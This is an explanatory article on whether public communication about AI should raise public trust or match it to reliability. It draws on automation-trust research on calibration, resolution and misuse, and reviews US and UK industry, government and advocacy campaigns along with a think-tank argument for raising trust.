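# Raising public trust in AI or matching trust to reliability: two goals of public communication

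## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Public communication about artificial intelligence (AI) includes everything that governments, companies, advocacy groups and researchers tell ordinary people about AI systems, whether through advertising, official campaigns, product warnings or school lessons. Much of it aims to influence how much people trust AI. Many governments and firms treat a rise in public trust as a success in itself, because people who distrust a useful technology miss its benefits. Most researchers who study how people work with automated machines think trust should match how well the machine performs, so a good message will sometimes lower it. Others argue that few people can judge an AI system for themselves, and that the public would do better to rely on institutions that check AI on its behalf.

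These positions are easy to confuse because "trust" in ordinary speech covers both what people feel about a system and what they do with it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, separated the two, and much later research starts from their definitions. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may be unable to check the answer and may come to harm if it is wrong. The question of trust hardly arises when they ask for a limerick, because they risk nothing.

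Reliance is what he does next, whether he takes the pills or rings a pharmacist. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Trust alone doesn't determine reliance. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, and an employee whose firm has built AI into the payroll relies on it whatever she thinks of it.

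The management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See acknowledged that this was the most widely used definition, but they still defined trust as an attitude because intentions and acts also reflect workload, self-confidence and other factors. Survey questions about trusting AI measure an attitude, while figures on how many people use AI measure behaviour, so a rise in one is not, on its own, evidence of a rise in the other.

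Reliability is how often a system performs correctly on a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions are easy to leave out, but they can change how often a system's warnings are correct. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of every 100 real faults and goes off wrongly in 1 of every 100 cases without a fault. If half of all cases are faults, nearly every alarm is genuine. If one case in a thousand is a fault, about ten alarms in eleven are false, even though the error rates are the same.

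Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. It consists of the properties that make someone or something deserve trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill lists as competence, honesty and reliability. Lee and See sorted the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A product can perform well but have an untrustworthy purpose, as when an accurate shopping assistant steers its users towards whatever earns its maker the most. But in their diagram of well-matched trust, Lee and See use capability to represent all of trustworthiness, and experimenters tend to do the same because capability is the part they can measure.

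*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, defines reliability as a property of the automation and trust as a property of the human. Members of the public may not distinguish such concepts when a researcher asks about them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a representative British sample of 418 people each saw 15 outputs from an AI that classifies skin lesions. They rated their trust in each output, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and had difficulty telling these apart. A survey question about trust may therefore measure people's guesses about accuracy, or the reverse.

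### Where the idea of calibration came from

Kelly and colleagues trace the experimental work on trust in machines to Neville Moray's group at Toronto, and above all to the doctoral studies of Bonnie Muir, who examined how people supervise automated plant, machinery that few members of the public ever see. According to *How Much Trust is Enough* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), Muir proposed that designers make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, give users explicit criteria for judging it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct badly adjusted trust. Following these proposals would sometimes require designers to reduce users' trust.

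Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments in which operators ran a simulated process and could leave a task to the automation or do it by hand. They used the automation if they trusted it and otherwise did the task themselves, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even a fault that didn't affect the performance of the whole system, so trust could fall while the system did its job as well as before.

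Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They argued that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that these often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is, as with the alarm that is wrong ten times in eleven. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where managers and designers automate a job without regard for the people left running it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, took it as established that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

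As an example of misuse, Lee and See described the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse was operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the machinery's potential benefits.

A missed error does not prove misuse, however. Kelly and colleagues describe a 1999 re-analysis in which Moray argued that operators whom earlier researchers had called complacent were probably behaving optimally. It is rational to check a machine less often if it seldom fails, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults. On this argument, a person misuses a machine by checking it less often than its record warrants, and a missed error is only weak evidence of that. The argument is also relevant to automation bias,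 the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss problems it fails to flag.

The concepts from control-room research apply to the general public better than the findings do. A plant operator watches one system for hours and sees many of its failures. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement may never learn whether the answer was right, so they have much less evidence for adjusting their trust.

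### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is over-trust and tends to lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See called this shortfall "distrust", but "under-trust" is clearer because, as Kelly and colleagues noted, a person can be right to distrust an unreliable system.

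If trust and trustworthiness sit on the same scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch is a subtraction:

gap = trust − trustworthiness

A positive gap is over-trust and a negative gap is under-trust. If a system merits trust of 0.6, someone whose trust is 0.9 has a gap of +0.3, and someone whose trust is 0.4 has a gap of −0.2. A campaign that raises everyone's trust by 0.2, up to the maximum of 1, closes the second person's gap but widens the first person's to +0.4. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, count trust as well calibrated if the gap in either direction stays within a threshold, which should be tighter when the stakes are higher.

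The gap between trust and trustworthiness is hard to measure. Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that estimates it during a conversation, and tested it in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. They could observe neither quantity directly. For trust, they combined whether the user adopted the chatbot's outputs with how the user rated it. Adoption carried about 85% of the weight, so their "trust" is largely reliance. For trustworthiness, they used a human observer's judgements of what was going right or wrong, which they say are not measurements of output quality. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys the research, and Ventura and colleagues warn in their own review that studies measure calibration so differently that they are often hard to compare.

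Opinion surveys usually measure trust but not reliability, so they can't show on their own whether the two match. Beltrão and colleagues showed 938 people short videos about facial recognition, used either by the police or for payments, and asked how far they trusted it. They argue that the highest level of trust is the wrong target, and that the answer "I trust it completely" may be a sign of over-trust. The warning is sensible, but their suggested healthy range, moderate to high, does not depend on how well the system works. Moderate trust is too much for a system that is wrong half the time, while complete trust in a pocket calculator is roughly right. The range has little to do with calibration unless readers interpret the scores in light of the system and its functions, as Beltrão and colleagues say they must.

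A person can judge systems poorly even when the gap is zero, so Lee and See added two further properties. One is resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. If one system is right 40% of the time and another 95%, and a person's trust in them is 0.65 and 0.70, the resolution is poor because a large difference in capability has produced a small difference in trust. The trust scores and the accuracies both average 0.675, so a pollster who looked only at averages would call this person well calibrated.

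Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person might trust a chatbot to fix grammar but not to cite case law. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes when the system's capability does, for instance after an update or when the topic moves to last week's news. Resolution and specificity are properties of an attitude, and they make possible a behaviour called discrimination, which means relying more on outputs that are right than on outputs that are wrong.

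People with a high level of trust can still be good at judging what deserves it. Lee and See cite studies in which people with a strong general tendency to trust were no more gullible than others, and were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. In a 1993 laboratory study of automation, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards machines detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting. This is a single surprising result under one condition, but it is enough to reject the assumption that a trusting public must be careless.

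### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows why the level of trust and the ability to discriminate have different effects. An AI answers 100 questions. For each, a user either accepts the AI's answer or rejects it and works the question out alone, getting 60% of such questions right. The share of the 100 that ends up correct is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − A)·h

where p is the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the user accepts, A the share of all its answers that the user accepts, and h the user's own accuracy. The term p·a counts right answers taken from the AI. The term (1 − A)·h counts questions that the user took back and got right.

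Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and is right 80% of the time. A user who can't tell which answers are right accepts 60% of them and answers the other 40 questions alone, with 60% accuracy. The user gets 48 right answers from the AI and 24 alone, for a total of 72. If greater trust raises acceptance to 90%, the total rises to 78, with 72 from the AI and 6 from the user. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in acceptance lowers the total from 48 to 42.

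| What the user accepts | Correct out of 100 if the AI is 80% accurate | Correct out of 100 if the AI is 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| 60% of all answers | 72 | 48 |
| 90% of all answers | 78 | 42 |
| Everything | 80 | 40 |
| 75% of right answers, 15% of wrong ones | 82 | 67 |

When a person is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers from the AI, a equals A, and the formula shortens to h + A·(p − h). Accepting more answers in this way helps only if p is greater than h, meaning the AI is more accurate than the person using it. For every ten more answers accepted, the person gets two more right with the better AI and two fewer right with the worse one.

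The user in the last row discriminates between right and wrong answers. With the better AI, this user accepts 60 right answers and 3 wrong ones, then solves about 22 of the other 37 questions, for a total of about 82. With the worse AI, the total is about 67, which is still higher than the AI alone (40) or the user alone (60). The gain comes from accepting right answers in place of wrong ones. If the number of accepted answers stays fixed, each such swap raises the score by one, whatever p and h are.

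Accepting every answer can still be better than discriminating this well. The user in the last row rejects a quarter of the AI's right answers, and these rejections lead to more errors as the AI improves. Once p passes about 84%, accepting everything is more accurate; at 95%, the discriminating user scores 88 and the user who accepts everything scores 95. For a task on which an AI is that good and the public is not, a message that simply raised trust would improve accuracy more than one that left people at this level of discernment.

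A correct estimate of an AI's accuracy, p, is useful because the user can compare it with their own accuracy, h. People do seem to make some such comparison. According to Kelly and colleagues, John Lee and Neville Moray found in the 1990s that operators' reliance on a machine depended on confidence in their own abilities as well as on trust in the machine. Two people can therefore trust an AI equally, and correctly, and still be right to rely on it differently because one of them knows the subject. Calibrated trust does not mean accepting answers in proportion to the AI's accuracy. A user who correctly puts an AI at 80% and accepts a random 80% of its answers scores 76, but would score 80 by accepting them all.

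The example assumes that h is the same on every question. Indiscriminate acceptance gives the same scores without that assumption, because the rejected answers are a random sample, but the discriminating user's score depends on it. If the questions the better AI gets wrong are also hard for people, the user might get only 20% of those right and 70% of the others, which still averages 60%. The discriminating user's score then drops from 82 to about 77, because the user can seldom correct the wrong answers they spot. That is just under the score from accepting 90% of all answers. The example also treats every mistake as equally serious, though a wrong dose matters more than a wrong film date, and it ignores the work of answering without the AI, which people use partly to save themselves that work.

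### What people trust when they trust AI

The discussion so far has been about trust in one system doing one task, but messages to the public are rarely that narrow. A woman who asks a health app about a mole might trust that particular answer, the app itself based on its past answers, "AI" as a class of technology, the company that made the app, or the regulator she supposes has inspected it.

Lee and See call this range, from institutions down to one mode of one machine, the "focus" of trust. The research they review on trust between people suggests that trust at one level does little to predict trust at another. One study found no reliable relationship between a person's general trust and their trust in specific partners. In workplaces, trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and fair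 it seemed. Trust in an institution can also substitute for knowledge of an individual. Lee and See note that the education and regulation behind engineering lead people to trust engineers they have never met.

In Muir and Moray's simulated plant, operators who distrusted a pump's faulty display also came to distrust the same pump's control system, which worked properly, but their distrust did not spread to other, independent systems. Those operators could tell the components apart. It is less certain that people who encounter many AI products under one name draw such boundaries, and the experiment cannot show whether they do.

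Of these objects, only the class, "AI" in general, cannot have a single reliability figure. Such a figure is hard to give even for a narrow kind of AI. Ventura and colleagues report that skin-cancer classifiers can match or exceed non-expert clinicians on curated sets of test images, but that their accuracy varies substantially across datasets and settings. Ding and colleagues count it among the design failures of their own chatbot that its estimate of trustworthiness started from a global benchmark score instead of evidence about the task in hand. For "AI" in general, any average would also depend on which products it included and how often people asked them each kind of question, and it would go out of date with every new release.

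An average would also be of little use to anyone who had it. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on one kind of task and 40% accurate on another, and a user who gets 60% right alone on either kind has 100 questions of each. The AI's overall accuracy is 67.5%, which is better than the user's, so a user going by the average would accept every answer and get 135 of the 200 right. A user who knew only which kind the AI did well and which it did badly, and could not tell good answers from bad within either, would accept all the answers of the first kind, do the second kind alone, and get 155 right. Accepting the same share of answers on both kinds would get at most 135 right.

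## Campaigns that try to raise or lower public trust in AI

Most campaigns about AI concern AI in general, for which nobody can give a single reliability figure. In the United States, they address a sceptical audience. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, and in every one more people held a negative view of AI than a positive one. Some groups spend money to change that view, and others to turn it into votes or laws. Few of them say how often an AI system is right. They mostly want support for a bill, a data centre or a candidate, which people can give or withhold whatever they think of AI's reliability. For example, a voter might want a data centre in Ohio for the tax revenue but still not trust a chatbot with a medical question.

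### Industry campaigns

During Joe Biden's presidency, TechNet, a network of US technology executives, launched television and digital advertisements about what AI can do. In its announcement, *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*, TechNet described the purpose as educating the public about how AI improves lives, grows the economy and keeps people safe. TechNet paid for the campaign itself and began with a six-figure purchase of advertising in Washington, D.C., where the viewers include the people who write AI laws.

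Linda Moore, TechNet's president, came closer than most campaigners to making a claim about reliability. She said people had been using AI "safely and responsibly for decades" to navigate traffic, search the internet and find films, and that AI was now predicting severe weather more accurately. Meteorologists could check the weather claim against past forecasts. The claim about decades of safe use is less helpful, because a good record in route-finding doesn't show whether a chatbot gives reliable advice on medicines. Moore also acknowledged risks and promised "a more balanced, fact-based conversation", but TechNet did not say how it would find out whether viewers became better informed.

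More recent industry campaigns focus on elections and laws. One network centres on Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise unlimited sums but must name its donors). Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The committee has raised more than $125 million according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, or more than $75 million according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

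Build American AI, the committee's nonprofit offshoot, can keep its donors secret. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in the group's first months, mainly to argue that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI. They also promised to publicise the opportunities AI creates for workers.

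By August 2026 the group had about $50 million and was turning to data centres, which had become a contentious issue in the midterm elections. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* names Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin as the first targets. The group said America should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment, and it praised Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use. Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills is a factual question, but answering it does not show whether the AI running there works.

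Build American AI also advertises a list of more than 500,000 supporters, whom it calls grassroots advocates. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026 on advertisements that collected sign-ups. If nearly all the supporters signed up through these advertisements, each name cost about a dollar. The advertisements asked people to give their contact details to help the US industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home.

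Some of Build American AI's advertisements told viewers that Congress must act now, or asked them to support President Trump's call for a national standard, though the group has never explained in detail what that standard should contain. A person who signed up after seeing one may have wanted stricter rules, but the group drafted a letter for supporters to send to lawmakers, proposing to "clear away unnecessary regulations". The list of people who signed up is therefore poor evidence of what they want from AI policy, and no evidence of how much they trust AI systems.

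A separate $100 million campaign promotes the Trump administration's AI agenda. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* identifies its founder as Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, who does not plan to name the donors. His organisation, the Innovation Council, wants voters to believe that America must win a race with China, and that this requires building data centres faster and having one set of federal rules. It also grades lawmakers, and has given an A+ to the Democratic senator Chris Coons as well as to Republicans. The grades are based on support for the administration's priorities and do not depend on how reliable AI systems are.

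AI companies also run their own advertising. MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a retro style in June 2026 to make its brand better known before a possible IPO. A month later, Wilkins (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, described new advertising by AI companies as an attempt to win back the public. Such ads can make a company seem friendlier without telling people how often its chatbot is wrong.

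### Government statements about trust

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, one year into the plan. In it, technology secretary Liz Kendall wrote that the country would succeed only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe". She also wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The report treats public confidence as a means to adoption, as does the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with its own proposals for building public trust.

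Kendall wanted people to believe that AI is safe but did not specify which systems or which tasks. DSIT did at least link the confidence it wanted to checks on the technology. It reported that the government's AI Security Institute, with £240 million of funding, had tested 30 of the most advanced models, and it announced an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI products. Public confidence could follow reliability if the tests are sound and people hear the bad results as well as the good ones. But as measures of success, DSIT published counts of activity, such as 38 of 50 promised actions completed and more than a million AI courses delivered to workers, and gave no figure for public confidence.

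In the same document Keir Starmer, as prime minister, wrote of giving people the "skills & confidence" to thrive in an economy that uses AI. That is confidence in themselves, which can have the opposite effect to confidence in AI. As with the plant operators of the 1990s, a course that made workers surer of their own judgement might lead them to use AI less.

In the United States, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had "trustworthy" in its title. Its first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, which the White House said would require reliable, repeatable and standardised evaluations. This principle applies to AI systems and their makers, and meeting it might or might not change what the public thinks. The order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. The White House's June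 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with Trump taking credit for encouraging innovation and speeding up "responsible AI adoption".

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The official reason, reported by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, is that the new name "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" undersold it. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) quotes him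 as saying that the new term "sounds much better" and is more accurate. Neither explanation mentions public trust, so calling the renaming a campaign for trust would be a guess.

The new name implies a claim about the capability of every kind of AI. Trump's order kept the existing legal definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so a program that recommends films counts as Super Intelligence. AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Anyone who understood the name that way would badly overestimate most of the products it covers.

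They might also be alarmed. Trump himself said in early December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful. The name could raise or lower public trust, but its effect is unknown. Governments also use it inconsistently. Giella found both terms on State Department and Energy Department webpages, and Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

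The administration promotes the term to schools through a competition and a White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The site's main message is that America is in a race and intends to win it. According to the site, whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic rewards. Accepting this message would not necessarily help a pupil spot a wrong AI answer to a homework question.

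### Campaigns for tougher rules

Groups that want stricter regulation say little about reliability either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid for an $8 million US advertising campaign to build support for regulating AI. Combs quotes two of the advertisements in *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, mentors and first dates "that shaped us" and be able to think for themselves, then says that machines cannot raise children. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

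The institute wants viewers to believe that AI threatens childhood, creativity and work, and that the public should have a say in its future. It presents much of this as questions, which viewers cannot check as they could a statistic. Megan Garcia, whose son took his own life after lengthy conversations with an AI chatbot, has endorsed the campaign. Her son's death is a serious reason to scrutinize such chatbots. But it doesn't show how often chatbots harm their users, and it has no bearing on AI that reads chest X-rays, which the slogan also covers. TechNet similarly generalized from route-finding to all AI, but in AI's favor.

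Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, is Leading the Future's direct opponent in the elections. It works with three political committees: one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one is bipartisan. The group says it has raised $80 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, notes that the group's other backers are not public, so about three-quarters of the money has no public source. Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", but Transformer pointed out that its only disclosed donor is a very large technology company.

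In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed safeguards. The project included more than $7 million of advertising and featured four members of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the intended audience as conservatives who say they want AI rules. Its message to them is that such rules are compatible with conservative politics and that these politicians deserve support for backing them.

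One of the four, the Florida congressman Byron Donalds, also has support from the opposing network, Leading the Future. It funded a committee that supports his campaign for governor, Michigan Public reported. When both networks promote the same candidate, voters can learn very little about AI from their advertisements for him.

Other campaigns target the companies. In March 2026 a coalition that includes the Heritage Foundation planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and public advertising, some of it about "harmful decisions of tech executives", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its launch video opens with the figure that 83% of Americans worry about where AI is headed, and attributes the lack of safeguards to spending by rich companies. The figure is evidence that people are worried, but not that their worry is justified. The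 accusation against the companies concerns their honesty and motives, which are part of trustworthiness, so it could be fair even if a company's products are very accurate.

### A campaign to inform

Let's Talk AI, a campaign by researchers at the University of Sheffield, aims to help the public understand AI better. It puts digital comics on bus stops and social media, and has a website with more detail. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, pays for the campaign, and the pilot runs in three places. Project lead Susan Oman and her colleagues spent six months asking residents about their fears, questions and experiences, and took the comics' characters and plots from those conversations. The first three stories cover AI in the media, in everyday life and in schools.

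Margaret Colling, a retired librarian, had the idea of using bus stops for the campaign. She had joined a people's panel on AI, where she learned that AI plays a part in decisions about benefits and healthcare, and that scam emails are becoming harder to spot. The campaign's main message is that AI already affects people's lives and that they are entitled to understand it. Oman's stated aims are healthy discussion and informed use, neither of which requires trust to rise or fall. Oman has also called on the government to back a national campaign.

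People can know where organisations use AI without knowing when it is right. A campaign built on what people want to know may also miss mistakes they don't realise they are making, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent. The university's announcement reports no evaluation of what readers learned.

### What campaigners count as success

The political campaigners measure their success by names collected, money raised and election results. Build American AI aimed for one million "activists" by the end of May 2026. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, dismissed its list as "vaporware", but he treats money as a similar sign of support. He said every dollar raised shows elected officials that they will not stand alone when they back safeguards. Candidates that Leading the Future supported had some success in primaries, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape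 as cash piles up* (2026).

These figures make sense if the real audience is politicians. Transformer compares Build American AI's list with the one held by Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto's list helped make light regulation look like a demand of ordinary voters, even though few of its members became effective organisers. A list can have this effect even if its members know nothing about the technology.

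None of these campaigns appears to have published figures for its audience's trust before and after, or to have checked whether its audience judged AI more accurately afterwards. Such a check could partly test a claim by Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, that leading the world in AI appeals to Americans "as people learn more about how it will enhance their everyday lives". People might equally learn where AI fails, and their support could then fall as their understanding improved.

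A simple experiment could test whether a campaign helps people judge when to trust AI. A campaigner could show the material to a random half of a sample, give everyone the same mix of right and wrong AI answers, and compare how many of each the two halves accept. If the half that saw the campaign accepted more right answers and just as many more wrong ones, the campaign would have raised reliance on AI without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Let's Talk AI could run a rougher version by comparing its three pilot areas with similar places that have no posters.

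The test also applies to advertisements for a data centre or a candidate, even though their makers never promised to improve anyone's judgement of AI, because these advertisements may still affect how people judge AI tools. A parent who has just watched an advertisement about machines and childhood may think differently about a reading app that works well, and a voter who has heard for months that AI will make America rich may check a chatbot's tax advice less carefully. The same experiment would detect both effects.

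## The case for raising public trust in AI

Few campaigners explain why a more trusting public would be better off. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, gives the fullest explanation, because it wants Britain to adopt AI quickly and thinks public attitudes are an obstacle. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) presents the institute's argument alongside new polling by the research firm Ipsos. The institute argues that a healthy attitude to AI includes awareness of its realistic risks and limits, and that low trust does harm when it slows the spread of systems that work well.

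### The argument from missed benefits

The argument starts from the claim that useful AI systems exist, such as software that assesses cancer risk, manages traffic or books medical appointments. Officials and doctors make mistakes too, so the institute asks only that a system improve on "an imperfect status quo". By the same reasoning, someone who refuses help from an AI more accurate than they are will make more mistakes.

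Distrust then keeps people away from these systems, and the benefits they miss are easy to overlook. A patient harmed by a wrong AI diagnosis can complain, but a patient with an undetected tumour may never find out that an unused system would have caught it. Distrust can also spread from a system to the service around it. When a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud, it warned of a "chilling effect" in which people who doubt the safeguards become less willing to share their data.

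The people who would have benefited lose out, and the institute worries that they are often people who already have less. Nearly half of UK adults had not used generative AI in the previous year. Confidence in AI skills had risen mainly among higher earners. It was low among workers in health, social care and education, although the government rates those sectors as highly exposed to AI. If useful tools spread only among people who already feel confident, the others fall further behind.

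Finally, voters' attitudes shape the law. The institute argues that misinformed attitudes can produce needlessly strict rules, or rules so lax that they eventually cause a backlash. Because too much trust can also lead to bad law, this part of the argument supports accurate attitudes more than favourable ones.

In *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025), Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, says most people want "reassurance that the technology is safe to use and works in their interests". He also says governments must make sure AI is safe and effective, without which the reassurance would be false.

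### What the survey found

Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025 for *What the UK thinks about AI*. It had recruited them by writing to randomly selected addresses, and it gave tablets to people without internet access. A panel of online volunteers would have included too many people who are comfortable with technology. In the survey, 39% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity, while 45% saw it as a risk to society and 59% as a risk to national security.

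None of these questions measures trust in an AI system. A bookkeeper may call AI a risk to the economy because she is confident that it will do her job perfectly.

When asked about barriers to using generative AI, people most often named a lack of trust in AI content (38%), ahead of privacy and data security (32%) and ethical worries (28%). But people can name a barrier without being stopped by it, and the institute found that trust in AI content was a significant concern even among weekly users. Younger people named lack of trust more often than older people, despite being more positive about AI overall. Among people over 55, the most common barrier was a lack of interest, which a campaign about trust might do little to change.

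The institute thinks younger users are probably more discerning about AI's limits. It calls the public's scepticism "rational", because claims about AI often come from laboratory tests that don't match everyday use. If so, some of the 38% are right to be cautious, and raising their trust without improving the systems would leave them worse off. The survey did not test whether anyone's distrust was mistaken, so it can't show how many are right to be cautious.

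Among the 1,868 respondents in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work at least once a week.

The institute ran a linear regression on the full sample to test whether the link between use and optimism held among people of similar age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity. It defined optimism as seeing AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for society. Weekly users were 20% more likely to hold this view than people who used AI less often. People who named distrust of AI content as a barrier were 13% less likely to hold it.

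These figures are probably percentage points, because such a regression normally yields them and Margetts and Mökander express another of its results that way. If 25% of less frequent users saw an opportunity, "20% more likely" would mean that 30% of weekly users did, while 20 percentage points more would mean 45%.

The paper's main text also lists trust in AI among the controls, but the notes do not. If the model included it, the 20 points measure a link between use and optimism among people with the same level of trust, so they are poor evidence that use raises trust. The listed controls also omit interest in technology and having a job that suits a chatbot, either of which could make someone both a frequent user and an optimist.

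### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

The institute cites genetically modified (GM) crops as one of two precedents for public opinion holding back a useful technology. It says negative perceptions have kept the market for GM crops small in many countries, even though the crops could help reduce hunger and malnutrition. This supports raising trust in AI only if the public's doubts were mistaken and caused the small market. The paper does not argue either point in detail. Some opponents of GM crops also objected to companies' control over seeds, a concern about purpose that no safety test could settle.

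The United States complicates the precedent, because farmers there plant GM varieties on most of their maize and soya land although many Americans doubt that the food is safe. Shoppers' distrust did not prevent this because farmers and food companies made the choice. Distrust blocks a technology when the people who distrust it, or the governments they elect, decide whether it is used. People can decide whether to use a chatbot, but they rarely choose the software that a bank uses to assess their loan application.

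The other precedent is Germany's decision to close all its nuclear plants by 2022, made after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011 and the protests that followed. The institute says the decision increased fossil fuel use, raised electricity prices and slowed progress on climate goals. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only in 2010, so Fukushima was not the only cause of the decision.

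The precedent illustrates how people can generalise from one failure to different plants in another country. But the failure was real, and greater trust in nuclear power beforehand would not have prevented it. The institute itself concludes that AI's supporters should try to prevent "Fukushima moments", which depends more on making systems safer than on raising public trust.

The institute also compares AI with vaccines. Public-health campaigns raised vaccine uptake by showing clear benefits, and the institute thinks political leaders should likewise build support for AI that improves people's lives. This is a better model than either precedent, provided the government copies all of it, including the trials each vaccine goes through before a health service promotes it. A campaign for AI in general would also promote untested products.

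### How the institute would build "justified trust"

The paper's stated goal is "justified trust", some advocates' term for trust that systems have earned. The institute says marketing or persuasion alone cannot produce it. The public must have confidence in the intentions behind AI, and the technology must work reliably for the people who use it and the people it affects.

The institute makes five recommendations to the British government. Ministers should talk about specific uses that matter to people, such as faster medical appointments, instead of growth forecasts and data-centre capacity. Departments should run small pilots of AI systems with varied groups of users, then publish what worked and what didn't. The government should give existing regulators more money and expertise, and support independent auditing and certification. It should fund training in how to use AI tools and how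 to check their outputs for errors. Finally, it should help people see AI at work through open days, a national exhibition centre and broadcast lectures.

Better evaluation and regulation could make AI systems more deserving of trust. Training people to spot errors might lower their trust in some outputs, but that also fits the goal of justified trust if those outputs are unreliable. The institute also suggests that messaging start with uses the public already likes, noting that 66% of people are comfortable with AI analysing traffic data and only 10% support its use for political targeting. This advice is harder to reconcile with justified trust, because popularity is a poor guide to how well a system works.

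The institute also wants each public AI project to include a summary of how the service would run without AI, emphasising the "poorer social outcomes" that would result. A department can't know that the outcomes would be poorer until it has evaluated the system. The institute wants ministers to celebrate British successes, including Babylon Health's work with the National Health Service, but Babylon collapsed in 2023, two years before the paper came out. Officials who choose the success stories can easily raise trust in something that has failed.

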